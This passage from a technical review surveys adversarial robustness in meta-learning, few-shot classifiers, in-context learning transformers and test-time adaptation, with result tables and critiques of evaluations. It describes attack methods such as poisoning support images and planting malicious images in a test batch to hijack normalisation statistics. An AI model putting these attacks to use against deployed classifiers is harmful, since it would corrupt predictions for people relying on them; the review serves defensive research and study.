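Attacking the support images as well did not improve robust accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet, MAML's robust accuracy went from 23.07% to 22.55%. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it fell from 95.85% to 77.73% and recovered only if the user also fine-tuned adversarially on each new task.

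Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, put these choices into one formula. Let R be the worst-case loss within the budget. They

minimise over θ the average, over tasks i, of [ L_query,i(θ′ᵢ) + γ_out R_query,i(θ′ᵢ) ]

where θ′ᵢ is the result of adapting from θ to reduce L_support,i + γ_in R_support,i

The weights γ_out and γ_in control how much robustness counts in the outer and inner loops. Adversarial Querying is the case in which γ_in = 0 and γ_out is so large that the clean query loss no longer matters. Wang and colleagues trained on Mini-ImageNet with one support image per class and a budget of 2/255. Robust accuracy was nearly the same with γ_in = 0 as with γ_in > 0, for attacks of up to 10/255. Adversarial fine-tuning on the new task then raised robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowered clean accuracy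 from 40.9% to 39.6%.

They concluded that robustness in the outer loop is enough. Differences are hard to see in scores so close to 20%, so Goldblum and colleagues' results on Omniglot are better evidence. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of their model trained with Adversarial Querying only slightly, from 95.85% to 96.14%.

Keeping the clean loss also affected accuracy. With γ_out = 0.2, clean accuracy was 11 points higher than with Adversarial Querying, and robust accuracy was about 2 points lower. Wang and colleagues then added contrastive learning, a second training task in which the network uses unlabelled images to learn to give similar features to different versions of the same image. They report that this version beat Adversarial Querying by 9 points on clean images and 2 points under attack.

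### Transfer learning catches up

In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation of Similarity and Class Concept Learners* (2024), Dong, Koniusz and colleagues compared these methods under AutoAttack, using a larger network, ResNet-12, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, averaged over 2,000 tasks with five support images per class. GR is an improved form of robust transfer learning from 2022, and RESISTANCE is their own method.

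| Method | Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Querying | 64.47% → 25.72% | 65.78% → 41.56% |
| Wang's robust MAML | 62.75% → 36.12% | 65.61% → 27.77% |
| GR | 64.60% → 47.59% | 66.99% → 50.91% |
| RESISTANCE | 68.79% → 50.52% | 74.83% → 58.76% |

GR was far more robust than either meta-learning method. Goldblum and colleagues had found the reverse with a simpler form of transfer learning. Training on small tasks may therefore matter less than training robust features well. AutoAttack was also stronger than PGD against robust MAML. With a small network and one support image per class, robust MAML's accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 27.61% under PGD and 15.39% under AutoAttack.

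RESISTANCE combines the two approaches by training two networks with the same architecture. One learns from small tasks, comparing query images with class averages as ProtoNet does. The other learns to distinguish all the training classes at once. Each minimises its loss on clean images plus a penalty for how far an attack can change its predictions. After every step, the method updates a third set of weights:

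θ_u ← 0.99 θ_u + 0.01 · ½(θ_s + θ_c)

θ_s and θ_c are the weights of the small-task and all-class networks. From the 40th pass through the data, the method copies θ_u back into both networks every ten steps to keep them from drifting apart. It also slows the training of whichever network is currently more robust, and starts the attacks on both from a shared perturbation for each class. For a new task, the features stay fixed and a logistic regression learns the classes from the support images.

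On CIFAR-FS, combining a small-task network with an all-class network gave a robust accuracy of 58.76%, compared with 51.17% for two all-class networks and 46.33% for two small-task networks. Some robustness also carried over between datasets. After training on Mini-ImageNet, RESISTANCE had 50.26% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-FS, compared with 30.97% for Adversarial Querying.

The researchers who designed both GR and RESISTANCE reported these figures, and some look odd. For example, on a third dataset, a robust MAML model scored higher under AutoAttack (18.75%) than under PGD (17.67%), even though AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD.

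### Attacks on the support set

All these defences focus on altered query images, but an attacker who can alter the support images can make adaptation produce a bad classifier. Suppose each image's features reduce to a single number, and a ProtoNet has five support images of cats, all at 0, and five of dogs, all at 10. It classifies anything below 5 as a cat. If the attacker moves one cat's features to −20, the average for cats drops to −4 and the boundary to 3. The classifier then mistakes every unaltered cat between 3 and 5 for a dog.

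Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, let the attacker change at most k support images, each within the usual budget. The attacker doesn't know which images the classifier will face later, so the original support set S stands in for them:

maximise over the altered support set S′ the loss of f_A(θ,S′) on S

The attack adapts the model to S′, measures the loss on S, and follows the gradient back through the adaptation to the pixels, as PGD does for a single image. It chooses which images to alter one at a time, always taking the one that raises the loss most. The table shows MAML's accuracy on unaltered Mini-ImageNet test images after adaptation to 25 support images, with ε = 8/255.

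| Support images altered | 1 adaptation step | 10 adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Random noise of the same size on ten images lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Starting from random weights instead of MAML's gave accuracies of 23.4% and 27.5%, so attacking ten images removed everything the model had gained from meta-learning. Xu and colleagues had selected tasks on which MAML's original accuracy was above 55%.

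In attacks on a single class, altering all five of its support images reduced MAML's accuracy on new images of that class to around 10%. Altering only the images of one class could also make MAML stop recognising another. This cross-class attack hardly worked against ProtoNet, presumably because ProtoNet computes each class average separately.

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, attacked Simple CNAPs, in which a second network uses the support set to adapt the feature extractor. They altered 20% of the support images by up to 5% of the brightness range (about 13/255) and measured accuracy on query images not used to create the attack. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 14.8% on ImageNet tasks, from 64.6% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.3% to 68.9% on MNIST. Ordinary adversarial examples placed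 in the support set reduced accuracy much less, to 42.8%, 51.8% and 85.8%.

The attack lost its advantage over ordinary adversarial examples when the attacker did not know the model. With half the CIFAR-100 support images altered and a budget six times as large, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model used to design the attack, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on one with a different feature extractor. Ordinary adversarial examples lowered the second model's accuracy about as much, to 29.9%. Simple CNAPs is still vulnerable to an attacker with access to its internals, but Oldewage and colleagues think the poor transfer makes their attack impractical because attackers rarely have that access.

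Neither study attacked an adversarially trained learner. Adversarial Querying adapts only to clean support images during training, so there is little reason to expect it to resist altered ones. Yin and colleagues tested ADML with altered support images, and it classified 58.1% of clean Mini-ImageNet query images correctly, compared with 41.5% for MAML. But they altered each image separately with FGSM, without computing the gradient through the adaptation, and this was the weaker approach in Oldewage and colleagues' tests.

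### Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

A transformer can learn a new task without changing its weights. It receives labelled examples, called demonstrations, together with the query and predicts the query's label in a single pass. The demonstrations act as the support set, so one round of adversarial training might be enough for many later tasks.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that this works for a simplified model and simplified data. Each task has two classes, which form Gaussian clouds around opposite points. A mean μ and covariance Σ describe the clouds in every task, but each task rotates them differently. The demonstrations are clean, and the attacker can move the query by a limited Euclidean distance b, smaller than the length of μ. Before the rotation, the most robust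 classifier weights the features by

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖ = b

With b = 0, τ is zero and w is the best classifier for clean data. Suppose the first feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Without an attack, the two features are equally informative, and the best weights, (2, 20), give 99.8% accuracy. But an attacker with b = 1.02 can easily reverse the second feature, which reduces accuracy to almost zero. The robust weights for this budget are about (1, 0.2). They rely mainly on the first feature and give 97.9% accuracy on clean data and 84% under attack.

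Kumano proves that one transformer with fixed weights can approach the best possible robust accuracy on every such task. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The transformer needs at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions that carry information, so it needs at least two in this example. Kumano also proves that adversarial pretraining produces such a model and that ordinary pretraining cannot, even with unlimited data. The robust model needs more demonstrations and can have lower clean accuracy. An earlier result by Kumano and colleagues covered only a single layer and gave no direct guarantee of robust accuracy.

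The theorems apply to transformers with linear attention, a simplified form of standard attention, and to data far simpler than photographs. They also assume that nobody tampers with the demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) drops that assumption for linear regression, using eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers. Adversarial training on altered demonstrations made these models more robust, which the paper calls surprising because robust regression is a hard problem. More demonstrations helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of them, but not a fixed proportion.

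## 2019–2025: Meta-learning for attacks not seen in training

Adversarial training works best against the attack used in training. To prepare models for unforeseen attacks, researchers have used meta-learning that treats each type of attack as a task, much as few-shot learning treats each small set of classes as a task.

An attack not seen in training can still closely resemble one that was. PGD, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM) all search for the worst perturbation within a budget, so a model that is robust to every perturbation within that budget withstands all three, as well as any search method invented later that keeps to the same budget. Attacks that move pixels around or cover part of the image with a patch change the image in a different way, and robustness to small changes in pixel values may not help against them.

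### A detector that learns a new attack from a few examples

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *MetaAdvDet*, trained a detector to recognise a new attack from one or five examples. Ordinary detectors need tens of thousands of examples, and Ma and colleagues argued that new attacks appear faster than defenders can collect that many.

The detector is a small network with two outputs, real and adversarial. Each task combines real images with adversarial images from a single attack. Training follows MAML, with a master network for the shared parameters and a working copy for the inner loop. For each task, the copy takes 12 gradient steps on a support set with one or five images of each kind, and is then evaluated on a query set of 35 real and 35 adversarial images. The master network is updated after every 30 tasks, using the sum of the query gradients. When a new attack appears, the user copies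 the master network and trains the copy for 20 gradient steps on the few examples available.

Ma and colleagues used nine attacks for training, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and five others for testing. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for real images. All the detectors in the table were fine-tuned on the support set before testing. Each cell gives the F1 score after one and after five examples.

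| Images | Ordinary network | NeuralFP | TransformDet | MetaAdvDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.495, 0.639 | 0.698, 0.700 | 0.662, 0.697 | 0.685, 0.791 |
| MNIST | 0.812, 0.852 | 0.780, 0.906 | 0.840, 0.904 | 0.987, 0.993 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.782, 0.885 | 0.798, 0.817 | 0.712, 0.879 | 0.848, 0.944 |

If half the test images are real, a detector that calls every image real catches no attacks but still gets an F1 score of 0.667, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. On CIFAR-10, MetaAdvDet with one example scored barely higher. NeuralFP used the best threshold for each task, so it could always get 0.667 by calling every image real. MetaAdvDet's clear gains were on the two simpler datasets and on CIFAR-10 with five examples.

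On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues' method did best against an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values, scoring 0.811 and 0.920. Against NewtonFool, which makes small gradient-based changes, it scored only 0.647 and 0.735. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that their method is especially good at detecting attacks unlike those in training. The difference may also arise because moving pixels leaves more obvious traces.

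They also designed a white-box test in which the attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together. They treated "adversarial" as an additional class, as Carlini and Wagner had done. The attacker targets the master network, and the detector then fine-tunes on a few of the resulting images before it classifies the rest. This order favours the defender, because an attacker who knew the method would expect the fine-tuning and attack the adapted detector instead. The defender also needs somebody to identify the first few adversarial images correctly.

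### Meta-AT: adapting the classifier

A classifier should recognise what an attacked image shows, even if a detector could reject the image. In *MAD*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called Meta-AT and a benchmark for classifiers that adapt to new attacks. They ran 30 attacks against a ResNet-18 trained on clean images and kept only the images that fooled it. They dropped attacks that produced too few of these images, leaving 22 attacks on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10. The journal version, *MAD* (2026), adds Tiny-ImageNet.

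In Meta-AT, the support set of each task contains clean images and adversarial images from five attacks. The query set contains other clean images and new adversarial images from one of those attacks. Meta-AT uses MAML's inner and outer updates, with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001, but the outer update averages the query gradients over 100 tasks instead of adding them. Because the query attack always appears in the support set, training prepares the model to learn an attack from examples rather than to resist one it has never seen. To defend against a new attack, Meta-AT fine-tunes the model on one labelled adversarial image per class for each attack.

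When an attack lowers accuracy, the main score is the share of that loss that the defence restores. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. YOPO and ATTA are faster versions of adversarial training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Restored, known attacks | Restored, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.82% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 82.75% | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| YOPO | 55.25% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
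| ATTA | 10.20% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Meta-AT | 88.60% | 90.7% | 73.0% |

Meta-AT beat adversarial training by about ten points on new attacks, but under the stated protocol, it was fine-tuned on examples of each new attack and the adversarially trained network was given none. A fairer comparison would fine-tune that network on the same images, as Ma and colleagues did with their baselines. The result for ATTA is not a useful comparison either, because its clean accuracy of 10.20% is about chance for a ten-class classifier.

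The adversarial training in this table is also weaker than the usual kind. It used stored images made against the original network, whereas Mądry and colleagues generated new ones against the network as it learned. The test images were stored too, so the results show how well each defence resists attacks transferred from an undefended network. The collection includes all four types of attack in AutoAttack, but none used the gradients or outputs of the defended network, whereas a white-box attacker would compute new images after the fine-tuning.

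Many of the 30 attacks are also closely related. Thirteen are versions of FGSM or PGD, and one of these is PGD with expectation over transformation, which adds nothing to ordinary PGD when the network has no random components. Peng and colleagues divided the attacks into known and new partly by year of publication, but a later attack may not differ much from an earlier one.

A second score multiplies the restored share by e⁻ᵗ, where t is the time in hours. Adversarial training took 2.73 hours, which cuts its score to about 6.5% of the restored share. Meta-AT took 0.021 hours, which cuts its score by only about 2%. But Meta-AT's time appears to cover only the adaptation to a new attack and to exclude the meta-training before it. The combined score therefore measures how quickly a prepared model can adapt, not how much computation the whole defence needs.

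### Meta Invariance Defense: no examples of the new attack

In *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) objected that a classifier in use has no examples to adapt from. Their method therefore tries to learn features that stay the same under any attack, and leaves the model unchanged after training.

It trains on targeted and untargeted versions of PGD and MIM, four attacks in all. Each round holds one of them back:

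1. Measure the loss on images from three of the attacks, L_three(θ).
2. Take a temporary step to reduce it: θ′ = θ − α ∇ L_three(θ).
3. Measure the temporary model's loss on the fourth attack, L_fourth(θ′).
4. Update the original parameters to reduce both: θ ← θ − γ ∇ [L_three(θ) + β L_fourth(θ′)].

For a small step α, the loss on the fourth attack is approximately

L_fourth(θ′) ≈ L_fourth(θ) − α ∇L_fourth(θ) · ∇L_three(θ)

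If the two gradients have length 1 and α = 0.1, the last term lowers the loss by 0.1 when they point in the same direction, leaves it unchanged when they are perpendicular, and raises it by 0.1 when they point in opposite directions. Training therefore favours parameters for which learning to resist three attacks also helps against the fourth. However, PGD and MIM are so similar that the model may learn little from this about other kinds of attack.

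The loss compares two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher is trained on clean images and then fixed. It has an encoder that extracts features, a decoder that turns features back into an image, and a classifier. The student is an encoder that receives the attacked image and learns to produce the features that the teacher extracts from the clean original. The decoder turns the student's features into an image, and the features that the teacher extracts from this image must also match those of the original. Finally, the teacher's classifier must predict the correct label from the student's features.

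The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attacks. FGSM, BIM and AutoAttack were the attacks not used in training.

| Network | No attack | PGD | MIM | FGSM | BIM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.99% | 2.02% | 10.71% | 9.71% | 9.76% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 63.24% | 57.70% | 57.45% | 35.72% | 70.77% | 50.88% |
| Meta Invariance Defense | 64.48% | 69.88% | 68.08% | 41.63% | 62.24% | 53.29% |

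These figures cannot be robust accuracies in the usual sense. The defended network was more accurate under PGD than on clean images, but robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. FGSM, which takes only one step, also lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did. If both attacks had the same budget, true robust accuracy is at most 41.63%.

A likely explanation is that the attacks did not target the defended network. Zhang and colleagues write that their white-box attacks target the model under test, but also that they generated the attacks on the teacher and kept them fixed. Images made on the teacher would test only whether the attacks transfer to the student, and some could even be easier for the student to classify than the originals. MIM images made on a separately trained substitute network lowered the student's accuracy to 52.69%, well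 below the supposed white-box result. They suggest that this happened because the defence had not learned the black-box attacker's strategy, but an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it.

The perturbation budget is another reason for doubt. The stated default is 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller budget, so 53.29% at the larger one would be extraordinary if the attack had targeted the defended network.

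Even on these tests, meta-learning added little. Training on the same attacks without the held-out attack or the teacher gave 50.24% under AutoAttack. Adding the held-out attack raised this to 52.43%, and the complete method reached 53.29%.

The unseen attacks in the table also resemble those in training, since FGSM, BIM and two of AutoAttack's four attacks are closely related to PGD. The defence did worse against attacks that work differently. On MNIST, its accuracy was 58.76% under JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, compared with 83.25% for an older defence, ARN. Its accuracy was at least 93% under every other attack in the main comparison. On CIFAR-10, AdvDrop, which removes detail from an image, reduced the defence's accuracy to 16.31%, compared with 12.58% for adversarial training and 10.78% for an ordinary network.

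### Learning how to update a network

Meta-learning can also change the training procedure. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Learning to Learn from Mistakes*, replaced the usual gradient step with a meta-optimiser, a small recurrent network that takes each parameter's gradient and returns the change to make. The same network updates every parameter but keeps a separate memory for each, so it can learn behaviour such as momentum.

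They first trained the meta-optimiser by having it train a classifier on adversarial examples. They then used it to train a new classifier, hoping its updates would produce robustness without the need to generate more attacks. On MNIST, the classifier had 20 hidden units and trained for 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, it had three convolutional layers and trained for 1,000 steps.

The loss on adversarial images was similar to the loss with Adam, a standard optimiser, and sometimes lower. A meta-optimiser trained only on clean images did worse. With PGD on CIFAR-10, the improvements over Adam were small.

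Serban and colleagues reported these results as loss curves, without robust accuracies, and a lower loss does not show how many images a network classifies correctly. They also describe the second phase inconsistently. They write that the new classifier trained only on clean images, but elsewhere they say it trained on both clean and adversarial images, and the loss weight they give for this phase would leave out the clean images. If the training included adversarial examples, the experiment does not show that the meta-optimiser can transfer robustness without them.

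They acknowledge that such optimisers do not transfer between activation functions or noticeably different architectures. A meta-optimiser trained on ReLU networks, for example, cannot train networks with sigmoid units. The "new models" in these experiments were new networks similar in design to those used to train the optimiser.

### Learning where the attack should start

*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) uses meta-learning to improve the attack that the model is trained against. A universal patch is a small picture that can fool a model when pasted onto many different images, as a printed sign in a street might. Its pixels can be changed by any amount, but it covers only part of the image.

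Adversarial training against such patches is expensive because each patch must work on many images, and the best patch changes whenever the model does. An earlier method, universal adversarial training, kept one patch and updated it by a single step per batch. Metzen and colleagues instead kept 1,000 patches, each with its own target class and step size. For each training image, their method works as follows:

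1. Choose five patches at random and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Improve it with five gradient steps, turning the stored patch Ξ into a stronger patch ξ.
3. Train the model on the image with ξ pasted onto it.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one: Ξ ← 0.75 Ξ + 0.25 ξ.

The last step uses Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that needs no second derivatives, to give later attacks a good starting point, so they can produce a strong patch in a few steps. The finished classifier is an ordinary network that does not adapt in use. Training took about two days on one graphics processor, only an hour longer than standard adversarial training.

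The table gives accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, with patches covering about 14% of each image. The last column shows the lowest accuracy across four attack methods.

| Training | No attack | Random starting patch | Patch started from a real image | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
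| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Universal adversarial training kept 41% accuracy when the attack started from random pixels, but only 9% when it started from part of a photograph. The patch size and the attacker's aim were the same, so changing the starting point was enough to defeat the defence. Meta adversarial training had the same weakness when its stored patches began as random pixels, and its accuracy fell to 23% under the strongest attack. Starting the stored patches from real images removed most of this weakness.

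The evidence is much stronger than for Meta-AT or Meta Invariance Defense because Metzen and colleagues computed new patches against each defended model instead of reusing the patches stored by the defence. They ran attacks of 2,500 steps with a range of step sizes and momentum settings, and also tried smoother patches and patches that had worked earlier in training. They averaged the results over five training runs. The meta-learning step also helped. Replacing the stored patch completely each time (σ = 1) lowered the worst result from 53% to 50%, and taking one gradient step instead of five lowered it to 45%.

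They also trained a traffic-light detector, which has to locate the lights as well as classify them. The patches covered only 0.45% of the image. Average precision, which falls when the detector misses lights or reports ones that aren't there, dropped from 0.41 to 0.09 for the ordinary detector and to 0.26 with universal adversarial training. With meta adversarial training and patches started from real images, it dropped only to 0.38. The detector trained with universal adversarial training missed few real lights, but the patches still made it report false ones, and many of these patches had come to look like traffic lights.

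All these tests used universal patches of the same size as in training. An attacker who designs a patch for one image has more freedom, because the patch does not have to work on other images.

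## 2020–2026: Models that adapt while in use

Unlike Meta-AT, test-time methods adapt using only the unlabelled images that arrive during use. Croce and colleagues divide them into two kinds. Input purification changes the image before a fixed model classifies it, usually through an optimisation meant to undo the attack. Model adaptation changes the model's parameters, normalisation statistics or internal activations to suit the images.

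### Adapting by becoming more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the model's own uncertainty as a training signal. For each batch of B test images, their method, also called Tent, adjusts the model to reduce

(1/B) Σᵢ H(f(xᵢ)), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because low-entropy predictions were more often correct on corrupted images, and because entropy rose with the severity of the corruption.

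Tent changes only the batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean μ from each feature, divide by a standard deviation σ, then multiply by γ and add β. It replaces the training-time μ and σ with those of the test batch, and takes a gradient step on γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. The new γ and β take effect from the next batch.

Tent shares each adjustment across a batch of images, because lowering the entropy of one prediction by itself would only make the model surer of the answer it already gave. For example, a two-class model might give four images the scores 2, 2, 2 and −0.5, where a positive score means the first class, and be able to adapt only by adding the same number b to every score. If pᵢ is the probability of the first class for an image with score zᵢ, total entropy falls at the rate Σ zᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) as b rises. Here that rate is 3 × 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.51,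 so Tent raises b until the fourth image is also assigned to the first class. Whether this corrects an error or creates one depends on the image's true class.

The table shows accuracy under natural shift, at the highest severity for the two corrupted datasets. In the last two rows, a model trained on one digit dataset was tested on another.

| Test images | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
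|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 32.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 28.7% | – | 20.2% |

On corrupted images, most of Tent's gain came from the new normalisation statistics, and minimising entropy added three to five points. Tent reached 56.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 52.6% for the best specially trained network that Wang and colleagues cite. It failed on the hardest shift, from MNIST to SVHN, where the original model was wrong on most images and greater confidence presumably reinforced its errors. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes later methods meant to prevent this, such as EATA, whose developers had found that adapting to high-entropy images can hurt accuracy.

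### Learning how to adapt

Tent adapts a model that has never practised adapting. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, used meta-learning to provide the practice. They assume that the training images come in groups, such as one per writer or one per type of corruption, and that each test batch comes from a single new group. The objective is to

minimise over θ and φ the average, over batches of K images from one group, of (1/K) Σₖ L(g(xₖ; θ′), yₖ)

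where θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ)

Here g is the classifier and h is an adaptation procedure with its own parameters φ. As in MAML, the outer loss measures how well the model performs after adapting. But h receives no labels, so the same K images can serve for both adaptation and testing.

Zhang and colleagues tried three forms of the adaptation function h. ARM-BN recomputes the normalisation statistics, as Tent does, but also trains the network on batches that each come from a single group, so that it learns to use those statistics. In ARM-CML, a second network turns each image into a vector, and the classifier receives the batch's average vector as an additional input. ARM-LL takes a gradient step on a learned loss, whereas Tent uses entropy.

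One example is a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a". An adaptive model correctly read it as "a" when the batch contained 50 characters by the same writer, but as "2" when it contained only two. The next table shows accuracy on the worst test group, followed by the average over groups. FEMNIST contains characters by many writers, and the models were tested on writers who were not in the training data. For the other two datasets, the models were trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others.

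| Method | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9%, 80.1% | 49.6%, 69.8% | 19.3%, 41.4% |
| New μ and σ only | 66.9%, 81.1% | 62.5%, 79.4% | 23.9%, 42.8% |
| ARM-BN | 72.6%, 85.7% | 71.1%, 80.9% | 27.7%, 44.9% |

Meta-learning helped most on the groups with the lowest accuracy, where it added 8.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 1.5 on average. The method can also adapt to images that arrive one at a time, and it came close to its full accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C within 25 images. These tests included no attacker, and the method depends on the batch being a representative sample of the new group.

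### Attacking a defence that optimises

Other researchers had meanwhile proposed test-time optimisation as a defence against adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10 with white-box attacks. Seven of the defences purify the input and two adapt the model.

If P(x) is the purified image, the attacker needs the gradient of L(f(P(x)), y) with respect to x. P may consist of 40 steps of gradient descent, and a gradient passed back through so many steps can vanish or explode. Some operations have no useful gradient at all. For example, a purifier that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A standard solution, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier exactly to get u = P(x), but treats it as if it had changed nothing when computing the gradient:

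∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y)

This works if purification changes the image only slightly. When purification takes many steps, the attacker can do better by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images, which pushes the whole sequence towards a wrong answer. With this refinement and 1,000 attack steps, Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a self-supervised purifier from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

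Croce and colleagues attacked defences with random components by averaging gradients over many runs, as for any randomised model. One of these defences, ADP, adds noise to ten copies of the image, cleans each with a generative model and averages the predictions. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, which approximates the gradient, although the exact gradient was available. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient, averaged over 200 runs per step, and accuracy under attack fell from 69.71% to 33.7%.

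An attacker can also avoid the optimisation by attacking the underlying fixed model and submitting the resulting images to the full defence. Several of the original studies had done this with AutoAttack, which returns the unaltered image whenever it fails. It fails often against an adversarially trained model, so most of the images it returned were unaltered. For SODEF, which adds a layer based on a differential equation, accuracy was 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images. It was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead transferred the images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the fixed model.

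The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. The last column compares the time per prediction with that of the fixed model.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Fixed model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control of activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
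| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purifier | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original, non-adaptive test. Its designers had claimed 50%.

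Five of the defences used an adversarially trained model. None of them improved it, and four (SODEF, Hedge Defense, AID-purifier and the contrastive purifier) made it weaker. Purification can itself cause errors. Hedge Defense changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are easier to change than correct ones, but this can push a correctly classified image across a nearby class boundary.

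The anti-adversary method could not have worked, because it changes the image to increase the model's confidence in whatever class it already predicts, so a wrong answer stays wrong. The higher accuracy came from flattening the loss, which weakens attacks that use gradients or scores. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

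ADP protected an otherwise undefended model, but its 33.7% is below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under AutoAttack, and that network needs no extra time per prediction. Croce and colleagues called the results disappointing but the approach promising, partly because a defence that uses more computation might force the attacker to use even more.

### Malicious images in the test batch

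When a model adapts to a batch, one person's image can affect the prediction for another's, which doesn't happen in an ordinary classifier. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who contributes a few images to the batch can change the prediction for an image that nobody has altered. This resembles an attack on a few-shot learner's support set, except that the attacker's images don't need labels.

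The attack works mainly by changing μ and σ. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the 190 benign images in a batch of 200, and the attacker's ten images all have the value 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.39. A benign image with the value 0.4 is then normalised to (0.4 − 0.5)/2.39 = −0.04, so its sign changes. Each normalisation layer adds another such distortion.

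To choose the malicious images M, Wu and colleagues solve

minimise over M the loss L(f_θ*(x_target), y_wrong), where θ* is the model after adapting to the batch that contains M

The attacker uses PGD and recomputes the normalisation statistics at each step, but ignores the change to γ and β because methods such as Tent take only one small step. The attacker therefore does not need to know which method is in use, but does need to know the model's current parameters and see everyone else's images.

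In most tests, the malicious images could contain any valid pixels. On ImageNet-C, ten of them in a batch of 200 made Tent give the target image the attacker's chosen label in 98.67% of trials, and five did so in 75.73%. The attack was harder on CIFAR-10-C, where ten malicious images succeeded in 23.20% of trials and forty in 83.87%. In an attack meant only to cause errors, 20 malicious images reduced Tent's accuracy on the benign images in an ImageNet-C batch from 54.6% to 25.0%. Limiting the changes to 8/255, which makes the malicious images look normal, only raised the number needed. With 32 such images, the targeted attack on ImageNet-C succeeded almost every time when the model adapted only its normalisation statistics.

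Wu and colleagues tried starting from an adversarially trained model. This greatly reduced the success of eight malicious images, but 32 still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. They also mixed the batch statistics with the training-time ones, which the attacker cannot change:

μ = τ μ_train + (1 − τ) μ_batch, and likewise for σ²

A larger τ protects the model more but lets it adapt less. With τ = 0.6 and an adversarially trained model, attacks using 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time, and the model lost little accuracy on corrupted images. Using only training-time statistics in the last few layers, where the attack distorts the features most, gave further protection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with more malicious images may still defeat these measures.

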